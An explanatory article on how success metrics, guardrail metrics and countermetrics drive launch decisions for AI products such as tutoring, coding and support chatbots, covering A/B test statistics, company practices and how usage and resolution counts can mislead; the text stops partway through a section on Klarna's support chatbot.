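# Success metrics and guardrail metrics for AI products, and what they miss about user experience

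## What are success metrics, guardrail metrics and countermetrics?

Success metrics and guardrail metrics are numbers that companies use to decide whether to release a change to a product. A success metric is one that the team hopes the change will improve, and an improvement counts in favour of launching. A guardrail metric is one that must not get worse by more than a set margin if the change is to launch. Companies that run search engines, online shops and streaming services developed this method, and the makers of chatbots and coding assistants have adopted it along with most of its vocabulary. The numbers usually come from an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one and compares measured outcomes.

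### An A/B test, worked through

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that helps pupils with maths homework. The team chooses the number of messages each pupil sends per week as its success metric, because the server logs already record it, it changes within days, and it seems reasonable that pupils write more to a tutor they find useful.

The team rewrites the chatbot's instructions so that every reply ends with a question to the pupil. Software then randomly splits 20,000 pupils into two equal groups. The control group keeps the existing version and the treatment group gets the new one. Every pupil stays in the same group for the whole week. The control group sends 120,000 messages, or 12.0 per pupil, and the treatment group sends 129,000, or 12.9, so the success metric is 7.5% higher in the treatment group.

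The team assigned pupils to the two tutors at random, so the groups should differ in ability, age or diligence only by chance. If weekly counts vary between pupils with a standard deviation of 15 messages, the typical difference between the two averages due to chance (the standard error) is about 0.21 messages. The gap of 0.9 is more than four times that, so the new instructions almost certainly caused it.

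Comparing heavy users with light ones, instead of splitting users at random, would not show whether a product change caused a difference in the metric. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) reports that Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel. The errors don't cause them to stay; heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less.

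The homework team's choice of metric is naive but realistic, since tests of real chatbots look much like the invented one. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving a conversational model already in public use, describes an A/B test for every model update, typically run for one week with 10% of traffic in each group. The main success metrics in these tests are two measures of engagement, which is how much people use a product, whether counted in visits, messages, time or active days.

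Platforms with over 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 such experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026), a paper that came out of a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. The lower figure works out to about 27 new experiments a day. Tests typically last from three days to three months. A social network may need less than a week, while a travel site may need much longer because people rarely book trips. The participants also agreed that test results are one of several inputs to a launch decision, alongside judgements about costs and benefits that the metrics leave out. But with so many experiments, teams can discuss few changes at length, so launch decisions depend heavily on which metrics they chose beforehand.

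### What a rise in messages means

The homework test showed that the new instructions produce more messages, but not that more messages are good for pupils. A pupil may write more because the closing questions get them to work through the problem, or because help that used to take one reply now takes four. Messages per pupil is a proxy metric, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard or slow to measure, in this case learning.

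Evidence from real tutors is mixed. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon et al., 2026) reports live experiments with Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. In one experiment, the team reduced the guidance that a separate maths-checking program gave the tutor. The number of turns per conversation rose by 7.66%, while cognitive engagement, a measure of whether pupils actively work on the problem rather than just ask for the answer, fell by 18.09%. The tutor also gave away final answers 85.5% less often, and the team thinks pupils responded by asking for them more passively. Some of the extra turns were therefore probably repeated requests for answers. These results don't show that the change was bad, since withholding answers was part of the aim and the list of significant effects doesn't include whether pupils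 got the next problem right.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for message counts. It measured how much students improved on questions modelled on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, after an hour of tutoring. In the maths sessions, students who sent more messages did more correct practice, and those who did more correct practice improved more. These are correlations, and a keen student might well do all three. The participants were also mostly 18 to 23 years old and had agreed to an hour of study, unlike a thirteen-year-old who wants to finish quickly. Still, the message count carries some information about learning, though how much depends on why it changed.

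### Guardrail metrics and countermetrics

One remedy is to keep the success metric and track other metrics alongside it. The homework team might measure the share of pupils who solve the next problem without help, and agree in advance to accept a fall of at most one percentage point. This limit is the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening of a guardrail metric that a team will accept.

This guardrail is also a countermetric because the team chose it to measure something that chasing messages is likely to damage. To find countermetrics, Constable (2018), in *Every Critical Metric Needs a Counter Metric*, suggests asking which shortcuts or gaming an ambitious target invites and what people might neglect while pursuing it. He recommends limiting them to between one and three. For the homework tutor, an obvious shortcut is to give help in fragments so that pupils have to keep asking,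 which a count of messages per solved problem would reveal. The team would probably neglect whether pupils can manage alone.

Companies define "guardrail" differently. Some reserve it for metrics that track the health of the whole product or company. Microsoft's advice to experimenters places guardrail metrics in a core set that teams should compute for every experiment in a product, whatever the feature. Airbnb uses guardrails to stop one team from improving its own metrics at the expense of another's, according to InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021). Its system flagged about 25 experiments a month for review, and roughly five of those were stopped at that stage. Khan Academy's definition is narrower still. Its guardrail metrics are the rate of server errors and a count of conversations, which are meant to show quickly when an experiment has gone wrong and should stop. It calls measures that a team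 might trade against learning, such as response time, "secondary metrics".

Some sources use "guardrail metric" for nearly any metric that a team does not want to harm. Amazon's developer documentation, *A/B Testing Metric and Configuration Attributes*, applies the term to whatever metrics the experimenter sets up to detect unexpected regressions. *Counter Metrics*, a glossary entry from the experimentation software company Statsig, treats "counter metrics" and "guardrail metrics" as synonyms. It is more convenient to use "guardrail metric" in the broad sense and keep "countermetric" for a guardrail chosen to check a particular success metric. The distinction matters in practice because a company can apply a good standing list of crash rates, loading times and revenue figures to every test and still have no metric that would detect a pupil writing more but learning less.

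A metric's label depends on how a team uses it. Khan Academy's primary success metric for its exercises is how often pupils get the next problem right on their own, which is a countermetric in the homework example.

### Four classes at Spotify

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024), a paper from Spotify, sorts metrics into four classes and illustrates them with a test of a change meant to get people to play more music.

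| Class | What the team wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Success metric | Did it improve? | Minutes of music played |
| Guardrail metric | Is any worsening smaller than the agreed margin? | Minutes of podcasts played |
| Deterioration metric | Is there evidence that it got worse? | Share of users who experience a crash; also both metrics above |
| Quality metric | Was the experiment itself sound? | Sample ratio mismatch |

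Podcast minutes are in the table because listeners might simply swap podcasts for music, leaving total listening where it was.

To pass a guardrail metric, a team needs evidence that any fall is smaller than the margin. A deterioration metric blocks the launch only if the data show a decline, so an inconclusive result passes here but would fail a guardrail metric. Spotify also checks every success and guardrail metric for deterioration, because a change meant to raise a metric can lower it.

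Quality metrics are used to check the experiment rather than the product. The standard one is sample ratio mismatch, a difference between the planned and actual split of users. If the homework team assigns equal halves but the logs contain 10,000 pupils from the control group and only 9,400 from the treatment group, the gap is probably not due to chance. The new version may be failing to load on old phones, so that pupils with those phones are missing from the treatment group. The two groups would then no longer be comparable, even if the other metrics looked healthy.

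Spotify's *What is a Guardrail Metric?* says the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect regressions. It also says the figure includes tests where the success metric merely failed to improve, so it overstates how often guardrails alone catch harm.

### One number for everything

A team can also combine its concerns in an overall evaluation criterion, a single measure, often made up of several others, by which it judges whether a change succeeded. Kohavi and colleagues explain the need for one with a case from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. In 2012 an employee proposed longer headlines for advertisements. When a developer later tried them, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. But revenue is not enough to judge a change by, because Bing could also raise it by filling the page with advertisements. Bing's criterion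 therefore weighs revenue against other measures, including sessions per user, and those did not significantly worsen with the longer headlines.

The choice of weights can determine whether a change looks like a success or a failure. Suppose the homework team scores each change as the percentage change in messages plus *w* times the percentage change in the share of pupils who solve the next problem alone. Messages rise by 7.5%, and that share falls from 60% to 58.2%, a relative drop of 3%. The change looks like a success if *w* = 2, because the score is 7.5 − 6 = +1.5, but like a failure if *w* = 3, because the score is 7.5 − 9 = −1.5. An A/B test can't supply the right value of *w*, so somebody has to judge how much pupils' independence matters relative to messages. Schultzberg and colleagues also object on practical grounds that a good criterion takes long research and broad agreement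 within the company, that a single criterion may not suit a varied business, and that experimenters can find a complicated formula hard to interpret. Spotify instead keeps its metrics separate and combines them through an explicit decision rule.

### Output filters and offline evaluations

AI companies also use "guardrail" in an unrelated sense, to mean a filter or rule that restricts a model's inputs or outputs. Udeshi and colleagues use both senses in the same paper. The primary guardrail in Khanmigo's software is moderation of what pupils type, while their guardrail metrics are the error rate and conversation count. A filter acts on a single message, whereas a guardrail metric is a statistic about many users that people check before deciding on a launch. A homework tutor could have a strict filter against abusive language but no guardrail metric for learning.

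AI products are also measured without live users, through offline evaluations that test a model on prepared prompts or tasks before its public release. Khan Academy keeps a set of 63 conversations in which its tutor once gave away the final answer, and developers rerun them on each proposed version to see whether it does so again. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says such tests are fast and repeatable and do not expose users to a bad version. It mainly warns that they can create false confidence when the prepared tasks do not match real use. Khan Academy's offline tests cover only a single reply, so they do not measure how a pupil reacts to it, and the organisation relies mainly on live experiments.

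In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tested how well offline scores predicted live results for an assistant deployed at Meta. They trained a classifier to predict from a conversation whether the user would return within six hours, used it to score candidate versions offline, and checked the scores against 113 later comparisons from eight A/B tests. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines how many of the predictions were right with how many of the real effects they caught. The raw score had an F1 of 34.3% and pointed in the wrong direction 31 times. After calibration on earlier experiments, F1 was 81.1%, with no wrong directions. That is accurate enough to choose which candidates to test live, which is all that Li and colleagues recommend; launch decisions still depend on randomised experiments. Because the score was designed to predict engagement,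 even a perfect version would predict how much people use the assistant, not whether it benefits them.

Some offline evaluations serve as guardrails that can block a launch, according to *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), a paper with contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and elsewhere. A rare but damaging failure may be reason enough to hold a model back even when its average quality has improved.

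### What counts as user experience

The A/B testing literature often defines "user experience" narrowly. Kohavi and colleagues list sessions per user among Bing's user-experience metrics, reasoning that people who dislike a search engine visit it less. This works tolerably for a search engine whose users can easily switch to a competitor, but less well for products that people use for long stretches and rely on to do their thinking. Chou and colleagues report that experimentation teams already struggle with coding assistants, where a longer session could reflect delight or frustration.

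User experience in the full sense is what using a product is like for a person and how it affects them, including in ways they notice late or never. It includes whether people understand what they have made or read with a model's help, whether they can still manage without it, and what happens to them afterwards. Chou and colleagues cite a study by Shen and Tamkin (2026) of developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. AI assistance impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, which logs of their sessions might not show.

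The homework tutor has the same difficulty. A pupil who can no longer start a problem without opening the chatbot will send many messages and raise retention, the share of users who come back within a given period. The pupil may also sincerely say that the tutor helps a lot. The trouble appears months later in an exam, which the company's logs don't cover.

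## How do metrics decide whether a change is launched?

An A/B test with many metrics usually gives a mixed result, in which some numbers improve, others fall and most hardly move. To turn this into a single yes or no, a company can write a decision rule before the test starts that assigns a decision to every possible combination of results. Spotify has published its rule along with the mathematics behind it. As Schultzberg and colleagues describe it, the company's experimentation platform recommends a launch if and only if four conditions hold:

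1. At least one success metric is significantly better.
2. Every guardrail metric is significantly above the worst level that its margin allows.
3. No success, guardrail or deterioration metric is significantly worse.
4. No quality test finds a fault in the experiment itself.

Conditions 1 and 2 require evidence in favour of the change. Conditions 3 and 4 require only that there is no evidence against it.

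### Testing for "better" and for "no worse"

Let δ be the true effect of a change on a metric, meaning the difference it makes to the average user, with signs chosen so that higher is better. An experiment can only estimate δ. A statistical test therefore starts from a null hypothesis, H₀, and rejects it in favour of an alternative, H₁, if the data would be very unlikely were H₀ true. For success metrics Spotify uses a superiority test:

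H₀: δ ≤ 0, against H₁: δ > 0

For a guardrail metric with a non-inferiority margin of *m*, it uses a non-inferiority test:

H₀: δ ≤ −*m*, against H₁: δ > −*m*

The guardrail test starts by assuming that the change does unacceptable harm, and the team needs data to overturn that assumption. In practice, the team checks a confidence interval, a range around the estimate that shows how far chance could have moved it. The guardrail passes if the lower end of the interval is above −*m*.

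Suppose the homework chatbot now has several million users. The team's guardrail is the number of problems pupils solve correctly each week, with a margin of 0.5%. The team tests three new versions.

| Version | Estimated change | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Shown to be within the margin? | Spotify's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1% ± 0.3 | −0.4% to +0.2% | No | Yes | Pass |
| B | −0.2% ± 0.6 | −0.8% to +0.4% | No | No | Fail |
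| C | −0.3% ± 0.1 | −0.4% to −0.2% | Yes | Yes | Fail |

Version B fails although its drop is "not significant". Its interval includes zero, so the change may be harmless, but it also reaches −0.8%, a bigger loss than the team agreed to accept. Spotify's *Lesson 1*, a training page for experimenters, warns that "non-significant doesn't mean neutral", because with a small enough sample any result can look neutral. If the estimate stayed at −0.2%, version B would need an interval narrower than ±0.3 to pass. That would take more than four times as many pupils, because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

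Many companies launch a change whenever the confidence interval for a metric's change includes zero. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, says most experimentation platforms still judge changes this way when the aim is only to keep metrics where they are. It argues that the check is lenient when data are scarce and too strict when data are plentiful, because a trivial drop can be statistically significant in a huge test.

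Reports on AI products use similar language. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), from Microsoft, compares a new model for code suggestions with the system it was built to replace. The new model's suggestions appeared 6.77% faster, with no statistically significant regression in how many suggestions developers accepted or dismissed. Readers also need the confidence intervals to know how large a loss the test could have missed.

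Version C shows a real loss within the agreed margin, and Spotify's own pages differ on whether it should launch. Spotify's glossary entry *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?* lets a guardrail pass if the harm is smaller than the margin, even when the harm is statistically significant. The training page and the published rule both block the launch, because condition 3 applies to guardrail metrics too. Schultzberg and colleagues defend the double check as protection against margins that experimenters set too wide. Alcain and colleagues describe its drawback. As tests get larger, smaller drops become significant, so a team that agreed to tolerate a 0.5% loss may end up tolerating almost none.

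### Correcting for several metrics

If a team tests a metric at the 5% level, a change that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to improve it. Spotify's rule requires only one success metric to improve, so each extra success metric gives a useless change another chance to pass. With eight independent metrics, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Spotify corrects for this by dividing the 5% by the number of success metrics (a Bonferroni correction), so with two metrics it tests each at 2.5%.

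Guardrail metrics need no such correction, because a change has to pass all of them. If a change truly breaches one guardrail's margin, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail by luck, and adding other guardrails can only make a launch less likely. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of an experiment with two success metrics and ten guardrails. Dividing the 5% threshold by all twelve would mean testing each success metric at about 0.4% instead of 2.5%, and the team would miss many real improvements for no benefit.

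Schultzberg is less convincing when he says that launching is still correct if a guardrail passes wrongly but a success metric has truly improved. The homework team's guardrail is there to stop a change that raises the number of messages but damages learning. The 5% significance level of the guardrail's own test limits the chance of wrongly passing such a change.

In Schultzberg's reanalysis of 1,296 Spotify experiments, the Bonferroni correction reduced the share of comparisons between a new version and its control that qualified for launch from 32.3% to 23.1%. The experiments typically had two success metrics and four guardrails, and they included rollouts, where a team already intends to launch and checks only the guardrails. Some of the additional launches without the correction would have been real improvements, but Schultzberg cites an estimate from another company's experiments that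 roughly 70% of tested effects are truly zero.

Guardrails require a correction for statistical power, the probability that a test finds an effect of a given size if it exists. In a non-inferiority test, power is the probability that a harmless change passes. Experimenters often plan for 80%. If five guardrails are independent and each has 80% power, a harmless change passes all of them with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the team would block about two out of three harmless changes. With ten guardrails, only 11% would pass.

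Schultzberg and colleagues limit the risk of wrongly blocking a good change, β, by splitting it between the guardrails and the success test. With G guardrails, the team plans each test for a power of 1 − β/(G + 1). For β = 20% and five guardrails, this is 96.7%. Each of the six tests has a 3.3% chance of failing a good change, so the chance that at least one does is at most 20%. By the standard sample-size formula, raising power from 80% to 96.7% takes nearly twice as many users.

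In their simulations with five success metrics and five guardrails, all independent, the full rule approved a good change 26% of the time without corrections and 86% of the time with them. Correlated guardrails would reduce the problem, because they tend to pass or fail together. But Schultzberg found that the correlation between metrics in Spotify's experiments was close to zero on average, so independence is a fair approximation there.

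In a non-inferiority test, the significance level limits the chance of missing a regression and letting a harmful change pass. More power reduces the chance of blocking a harmless change. Spotify's glossary is therefore wrong to describe the power correction as a way to avoid missing real regressions.

Adding guardrails can increase the number of users a test needs, which can discourage teams from including them. Schultzberg and colleagues report that experimenters hesitate to include some metrics because the required sample would be too large. If decision-makers then look at those metrics anyway, the company can run a smaller test but no longer controls the risk of a wrong decision.

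### How small losses add up

A margin limits the damage from one launch but not from a series of launches. If the margin is 0.5% and twenty launches each lower a metric by 0.3%, every launch is within the margin, but the metric falls by about 5.8% in total (1 − 0.997²⁰).

Whether such losses get through depends heavily on the launch rule. Suppose each change truly lowers the metric by 0.3% and the tests produce intervals of ±0.6%, as with version B. A team that launches whenever the drop is not significant would approve about 84% of these changes. A team that uses a non-inferiority test with a 0.5% margin would approve about 10%, but with intervals this wide it would also block about 63% of changes that do no harm. Larger tests are the way to avoid both errors.

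Alcain and colleagues warn that repeated testing can erode metrics over time when teams make what they call neutral launches, such as software upgrades and moves to new infrastructure, which nobody expects to improve a success metric. Teams often revise such a change and test it again until a version passes, so some versions pass only by luck.

They propose judging neutral launches by expected loss, which is the probability that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of that harm. For an estimate *e* with standard error *s*, and with no other information about the change, expected loss equals *s*·φ(*e*/*s*) − *e*·Φ(−*e*/*s*), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Expected loss distinguishes versions A and B, which both have a 74% probability of doing some harm because each estimate is below zero by a third of its interval's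 half-width. The expected loss is 0.12% for version A and 0.25% for version B, whose true effect is less certain.

Alcain and colleagues block a launch if its expected loss exceeds 1% and send it for review if the loss is between 0.3% and 1%. By those thresholds, version B would launch without a review, though it fails Spotify's test with a 0.5% margin. The evidence for the thresholds is thin. Alcain and colleagues chose them to fit an expert committee's decisions on 17 past experiments, 14 launches and three blocks. When they predicted each decision from the other 16, they got all 14 launches right but only two of the three blocks. Matching the committee also shows only that the rule is about as cautious as the committee, which may not have been cautious enough.

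Even a well-chosen threshold applies to only one launch at a time. To measure the combined effect of several launches, a company can keep a long-running holdout, a group of users who receive none of the changes made over a period, and compare that group with everyone else.

### Airbnb's escalation system

At Airbnb, failing a guardrail starts a review. InfoQ, reporting an account by Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes three guardrails:

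- **Impact:** the metric must not fall by more than an escalation threshold, *t*.
- **Power:** the standard error must be smaller than a set fraction of *t*, such as 0.8*t*, so that a team can't pass by running a tiny test.
- **Significant negative:** for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant drop counts as a failure, however small.

If a change fails any of these checks, the affected teams and stakeholders analyse it further. Most flagged changes go ahead after review, so the system mainly serves to warn teams before a launch if their metric is about to fall.

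Version B would not reach that review if *t* were 0.5%, because its estimated drop is 0.2%, its standard error of about 0.31% is below the limit of 0.4%, and the drop isn't significant. Spotify blocks the same result because it compares the lower end of the interval with the margin, whereas Airbnb's impact guardrail uses the estimate itself. Airbnb's leniency is a little surprising, since a false alarm there leads to a discussion rather than a blocked launch, so the company could flag more changes. But every review takes people's time, and a stricter power guardrail would make experiments run longer. InfoQ describes choosing the constants as a balance between protecting metrics and developing quickly.

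Airbnb can also set *t* higher for experiments that include a smaller share of its users, because these experiments would otherwise take longer to pass the power guardrail. The effect on the company may still be small, but a change that reaches few people can then do more harm to each of them before anyone has to review it.

### Metrics as risk management

Spotify uses A/B tests at least as much to avoid mistakes as to find improvements. Its *Beyond Winning*, from September 2025, reports that in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments, only around 12% of tests find a winning change. About 64% produce what Spotify counts as learning, meaning a win, a detected regression, or a neutral result from a test with enough power on every relevant metric. Spotify attributes the gap to the maturity of its product, which takes a good idea and good execution to improve but can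 be made worse by a single bug.

A margin expresses how much risk the company accepts. Spotify calls choosing it a product decision with no purely statistical answer. A team might accept up to 50 milliseconds of extra start-up time in exchange for more sales, but no loss in the relevance of search results. Schultzberg, in *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics*, argues that setting the margin improves decisions more than the test itself does, because people have to say how much of one thing they would give up for another.

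The size of the experiment limits how small a margin a team can use. In the first homework test, with 20,000 pupils, the 95% interval for messages per pupil would extend about 3.5% either side of the estimate. For a metric that varied as much, narrowing the interval to ±0.5% would take close to a million pupils, and even then a harmless change would pass a 0.5% margin only half the time. A small company therefore has to accept wider margins, run longer tests or find less variable metrics.

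Margins should also be set before results are known. Otherwise, a team that wants to launch version B could see its result and decide that 1% had been a reasonable margin all along, and version B would pass. Spotify prevents this by letting teams fix margins for a surface, a shared area of the product such as the mobile home screen, where 58 teams ran 520 experiments in one year. It also defines required guardrails for the surface, so that no team can leave them out by accident.

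Alcain and colleagues go further, proposing that a central board decide how much expected loss the company will accept in exchange for faster engineering, and how to combine metrics. The board could judge a launch by its single worst result, which suits metrics such as error rates that must not be sacrificed for gains elsewhere, or it could add up the losses using agreed weights.

New teams often lack the experience to set sensible margins. Spotify warns that teams that try too early tend to set them so loose that every change passes or so tight that harmless changes are blocked. Spotify lets new teams start with the weaker check for significant deterioration. According to Schultzberg, almost all teams use non-inferiority tests within a year.

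### Blocking a launch and tracking a number

Teams also need to agree which metrics can stop a launch and which only help explain the result. In Spotify's published rule, metrics in all four classes can block a launch. But Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* uses "quality metrics" to mean secondary indicators, such as searches per session or how far people scroll, rather than checks on the experiment. If one of these moves unexpectedly, the team should investigate, but that alone isn't a reason to undo the change.

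Letting every metric block a launch would be a mistake. Each additional check can fail by chance, so Spotify uses stricter significance levels for its deterioration and quality tests as their number grows. This limits false alarms but makes small regressions harder to detect. If a metric would not change anyone's decision, it is better to track it without letting it block a launch.

The same page gives an example of a blocking metric. A new search ranking raises the share of people who click the first result by 1.2 percentage points, but streams that start from a search fall by 0.8%. Under the published rule, this drop in a guardrail metric blocks the launch. The glossary instead says that the team faces "a real decision", and Spotify says elsewhere that a team may accept a regression if it is expected and the gain is worth it. The two accounts are compatible because the platform only issues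 a recommendation, which people can overrule.

*AgentX (2026)*, a paper on using AI agents to run experiments on recommender systems, describes a process in which failed guardrails can be overridden. An agent decides whether to keep, extend or discard each change. If a guardrail fails, the system escalates the change for human review, and a change that causes a moderate loss can go through an exception process if its benefit is large enough. The system checks each experiment only against the guardrails of its own business area and a few shared stability metrics, so that a long list of irrelevant checks doesn't suppress good changes.

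If any sufficiently large gain can justify an exception to a guardrail, the guardrail is a trade-off rather than a fixed limit. This may be reasonable for podcast minutes, but it's much harder to defend for a measure of serious harm, where the people harmed are often not the people who benefit.

### Fixed rules and judgement

The main argument for following a fixed rule is consistency. Schultzberg and colleagues write that without one, teams can hold themselves to different standards and nobody can say how often the company launches something useless or harmful. A rule also makes it harder to explain away bad results. People who have worked on a feature for months can usually find a metric that improved and a reason why the one that fell doesn't matter. If the rule was agreed in advance, they have to make that argument openly, as a request for an exception.

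Companies can also test a fixed rule on past experiments. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) used 123 past A/B tests at Netflix to compare rules by the total gain each would have brought in the company's "north star" metric, the main long-term outcome it pursues. They estimated that a new rule would increase this gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it. Informal judgement is hard to test this way because people can't redo past decisions under a different policy. But the estimate covers only the chosen metric. If that metric leaves out something important to users, a rule that is better at raising it may make their experience worse.

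The first argument for using judgement is that an experiment doesn't measure everything relevant to a launch decision. Even Schultzberg and colleagues say that decision-makers always use information from outside the test, although they recommend including as much of it as possible in the decision rule. Sigerson and colleagues say that people who know how an experiment differs from earlier ones may reasonably adjust its estimates, for instance when user research suggests that users' response will change over time. The measured effects also leave out legal risk, maintenance costs, and whether a change is fair to the people it affects.

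The later stage of the Copilot work shows that test results can leave a launch decision open. The team added code completion to its new model and changed how the editor presents suggestions. Developers dismissed 10.06% fewer suggestions, but that result was no longer significant after a Bonferroni correction. The model produced 20.98% more output, which takes more computing power. The estimated changes in how much suggested code developers accepted and kept were slightly negative but not significant. The team could use a rule to decide from these results only if it had already given each metric a role. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* states that "no single benchmark, metric, or scorecard captures the full editing experience", and the team also tested the product by hand.

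Human judgement is probably safest as an additional reason to stop a launch. If experts block a change that passed every test, the company may lose some weeks and perhaps a good feature, but it can investigate and try again. A mistake could harm users if managers launch a change that failed a guardrail, and the guardrail will protect users less the next time someone wants an exception. Companies should therefore allow both kinds of override, but the second needs a stronger justification, a named person responsible for it and a written record. Companies also have to treat a warning from people as a possible reason to stop, even when the metrics look good. OpenAI did not do this in April 2025, when it launched a ChatGPT update that some of its expert testers had found slightly off.

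## What do AI products count as success, and how can each count mislead?

A launch rule will approve a harmful change if the success metric rises when the product gets worse. In an experiment at Bing, a bug gave one group of users very poor search results, and a 2012 paper by Kohavi and colleagues reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a big success by those measures. Users searched again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results.

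To resolve the puzzle, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of distinct queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so a change can affect total queries only through sessions per user and queries per session. A user who has ten sessions a month with two queries each makes 20 queries. That total rises to 22 if worse results push queries per session up to 2.2, which is just more work for the user, or if better results persuade the same person to bring an eleventh problem to Bing.

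Only sessions per user should therefore rise, assuming that satisfied people come back more often. Queries per session should fall, but only if people still finish what they came to do, since the figure also falls when they give up. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but Bing had no good way to tell where one task ended and the next began.

A later experiment supports their choice. Sigerson and colleagues report that when Bing deliberately made its results less relevant, people put more effort into refining their queries for the same task, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. Sessions per user falls, but slowly, so a one-week test might have recorded only the extra queries. Most specialists at the workshop considered such reversals rare, but they listed changes to content quality among the exceptions, and a new chatbot model changes the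 quality of everything the chatbot writes.

### Active days, messages and session length

Chatbot makers rely on the same kind of usage counts, and people can have opposite experiences that raise each of them.

| Count | How to compute it | Good experience that raises it | Bad experience that raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active days | Days on which a person sends at least one message | Each visit solves a new problem | A wrong answer brings the person back the next day with the old problem |
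| Messages per user | Messages sent, divided by the number of users | The person gets curious and explores a subject further | The person keeps rephrasing a request that the model misread |
| Session length | Time from the first logged event to the last | The conversation is absorbing | The person is lost, rereads the replies and tries again |

Even sessions per user can mislead when the product is a chatbot. Suppose someone asks how to stop a tap dripping, spends an hour following bad advice and returns to ask again. If a session ends after 30 minutes of inactivity, this counts as two sessions, when good advice would have needed only one. Search engines have this problem too, but people often leave a chatbot to try something out and then report back. After enough bad advice they would presumably stop coming, as Bing's users began to, unless an employer or school has made the product hard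 to avoid.

Usage counts can also change when behaviour doesn't. Kohavi and colleagues describe a test in which extra code ran whenever someone clicked a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet recorded clicks rose. Browsers often fail to send the record of a click before they leave the page, and the delay probably gave them more time to send it.

### Silence and assumed resolutions

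A company that distrusts long conversations might prefer short ones, but those are ambiguous too. A customer may stop writing after one answer because the problem has gone away or because they have given up. Makers of customer-service chatbots have to decide which it was, because many of them charge by the result.

The software company Intercom charges businesses $0.99 for each conversation that its support chatbot, Fin, resolves. According to Sher's help page, *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is confirmed if the customer writes something like "ok thanks" after Fin's last answer, and assumed if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Under these rules, if a frustrated customer just leaves, Intercom counts the conversation as resolved and bills for it, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person.

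Some of the rules guard against false successes. A customer's silence after a clarifying question doesn't count as a resolution, and Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. But when a business has Fin collect information before a handover, a customer who asks for a person and then doesn't supply the information still counts as resolved. This seems to conflict with Intercom's promise on the same page that nobody pays when a customer has explicitly asked for a human.

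Osmundsen (2026), an Intercom customer, called an assumed resolution "not a very safe indicator" in a May feature request, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, and pointed out that even a customer who confirms an answer may later discover that it was wrong. Osmundsen proposed reporting how many people open a new conversation within a chosen period, and Intercom marked the request as released in June. A recontact rate helps interpret a customer's silence by using later behaviour, but it covers only people who come back and whom the software can recognise. On the same forum, evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, asked about people who return by another route. Someone replied that this was hopefully an edge case, but had not measured it.

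Vendors define success differently. Zendesk defines "deflection" as any conversation that doesn't end in a handover to a person, even if it ends with the chatbot's default reply. Front's help page *AI resolution rate (%)* defines the rate as the number of visitors who either mark an answer as helpful or leave after receiving one, divided by the number of conversations in which the chatbot gave an answer.

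These choices can matter more than the chatbot's quality. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 300 customers confirm that an answer solved their problem. Another 350 leave silently after an answer, 200 with the problem solved and 150 without. Another 100 leave after seeing only the default reply. A person takes over the remaining 250 conversations, including 150 in which the chatbot had already given an answer.

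| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Front's AI resolution rate | 650 of the 800 conversations with an answer | 81% |
| Zendesk's deflection rate | 750 of 1,000 | 75% |
| Fin's resolution rate | 650 of 1,000 | 65% |
| Problems the chatbot solved | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |

Front's rate is highest because its denominator leaves out conversations where the chatbot had no answer. A business could raise the rate further by letting the chatbot attempt only easy questions.

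In May 2026 Zendesk introduced a stricter test of whether a request was resolved. If the customer hasn't followed up after 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the outcome was satisfactory. Only conversations that pass count as "verified" resolutions and draw on the allowance that the business pays for; the rest are labeled "contained" and are free. This should catch cases where a customer left after a plainly irrelevant answer. But a transcript can't show whether a promised refund arrived, and a refund can take longer than 72 hours. Zendesk also runs the check that determines how much it can charge.

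### Klarna's support chatbot

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course on its support chatbot even though the chatbot's numbers were excellent. OpenAI, which supplied the technology, published figures for the chatbot's first month in 2024. It handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats, and did the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Satisfaction scores were on par with those for human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%.

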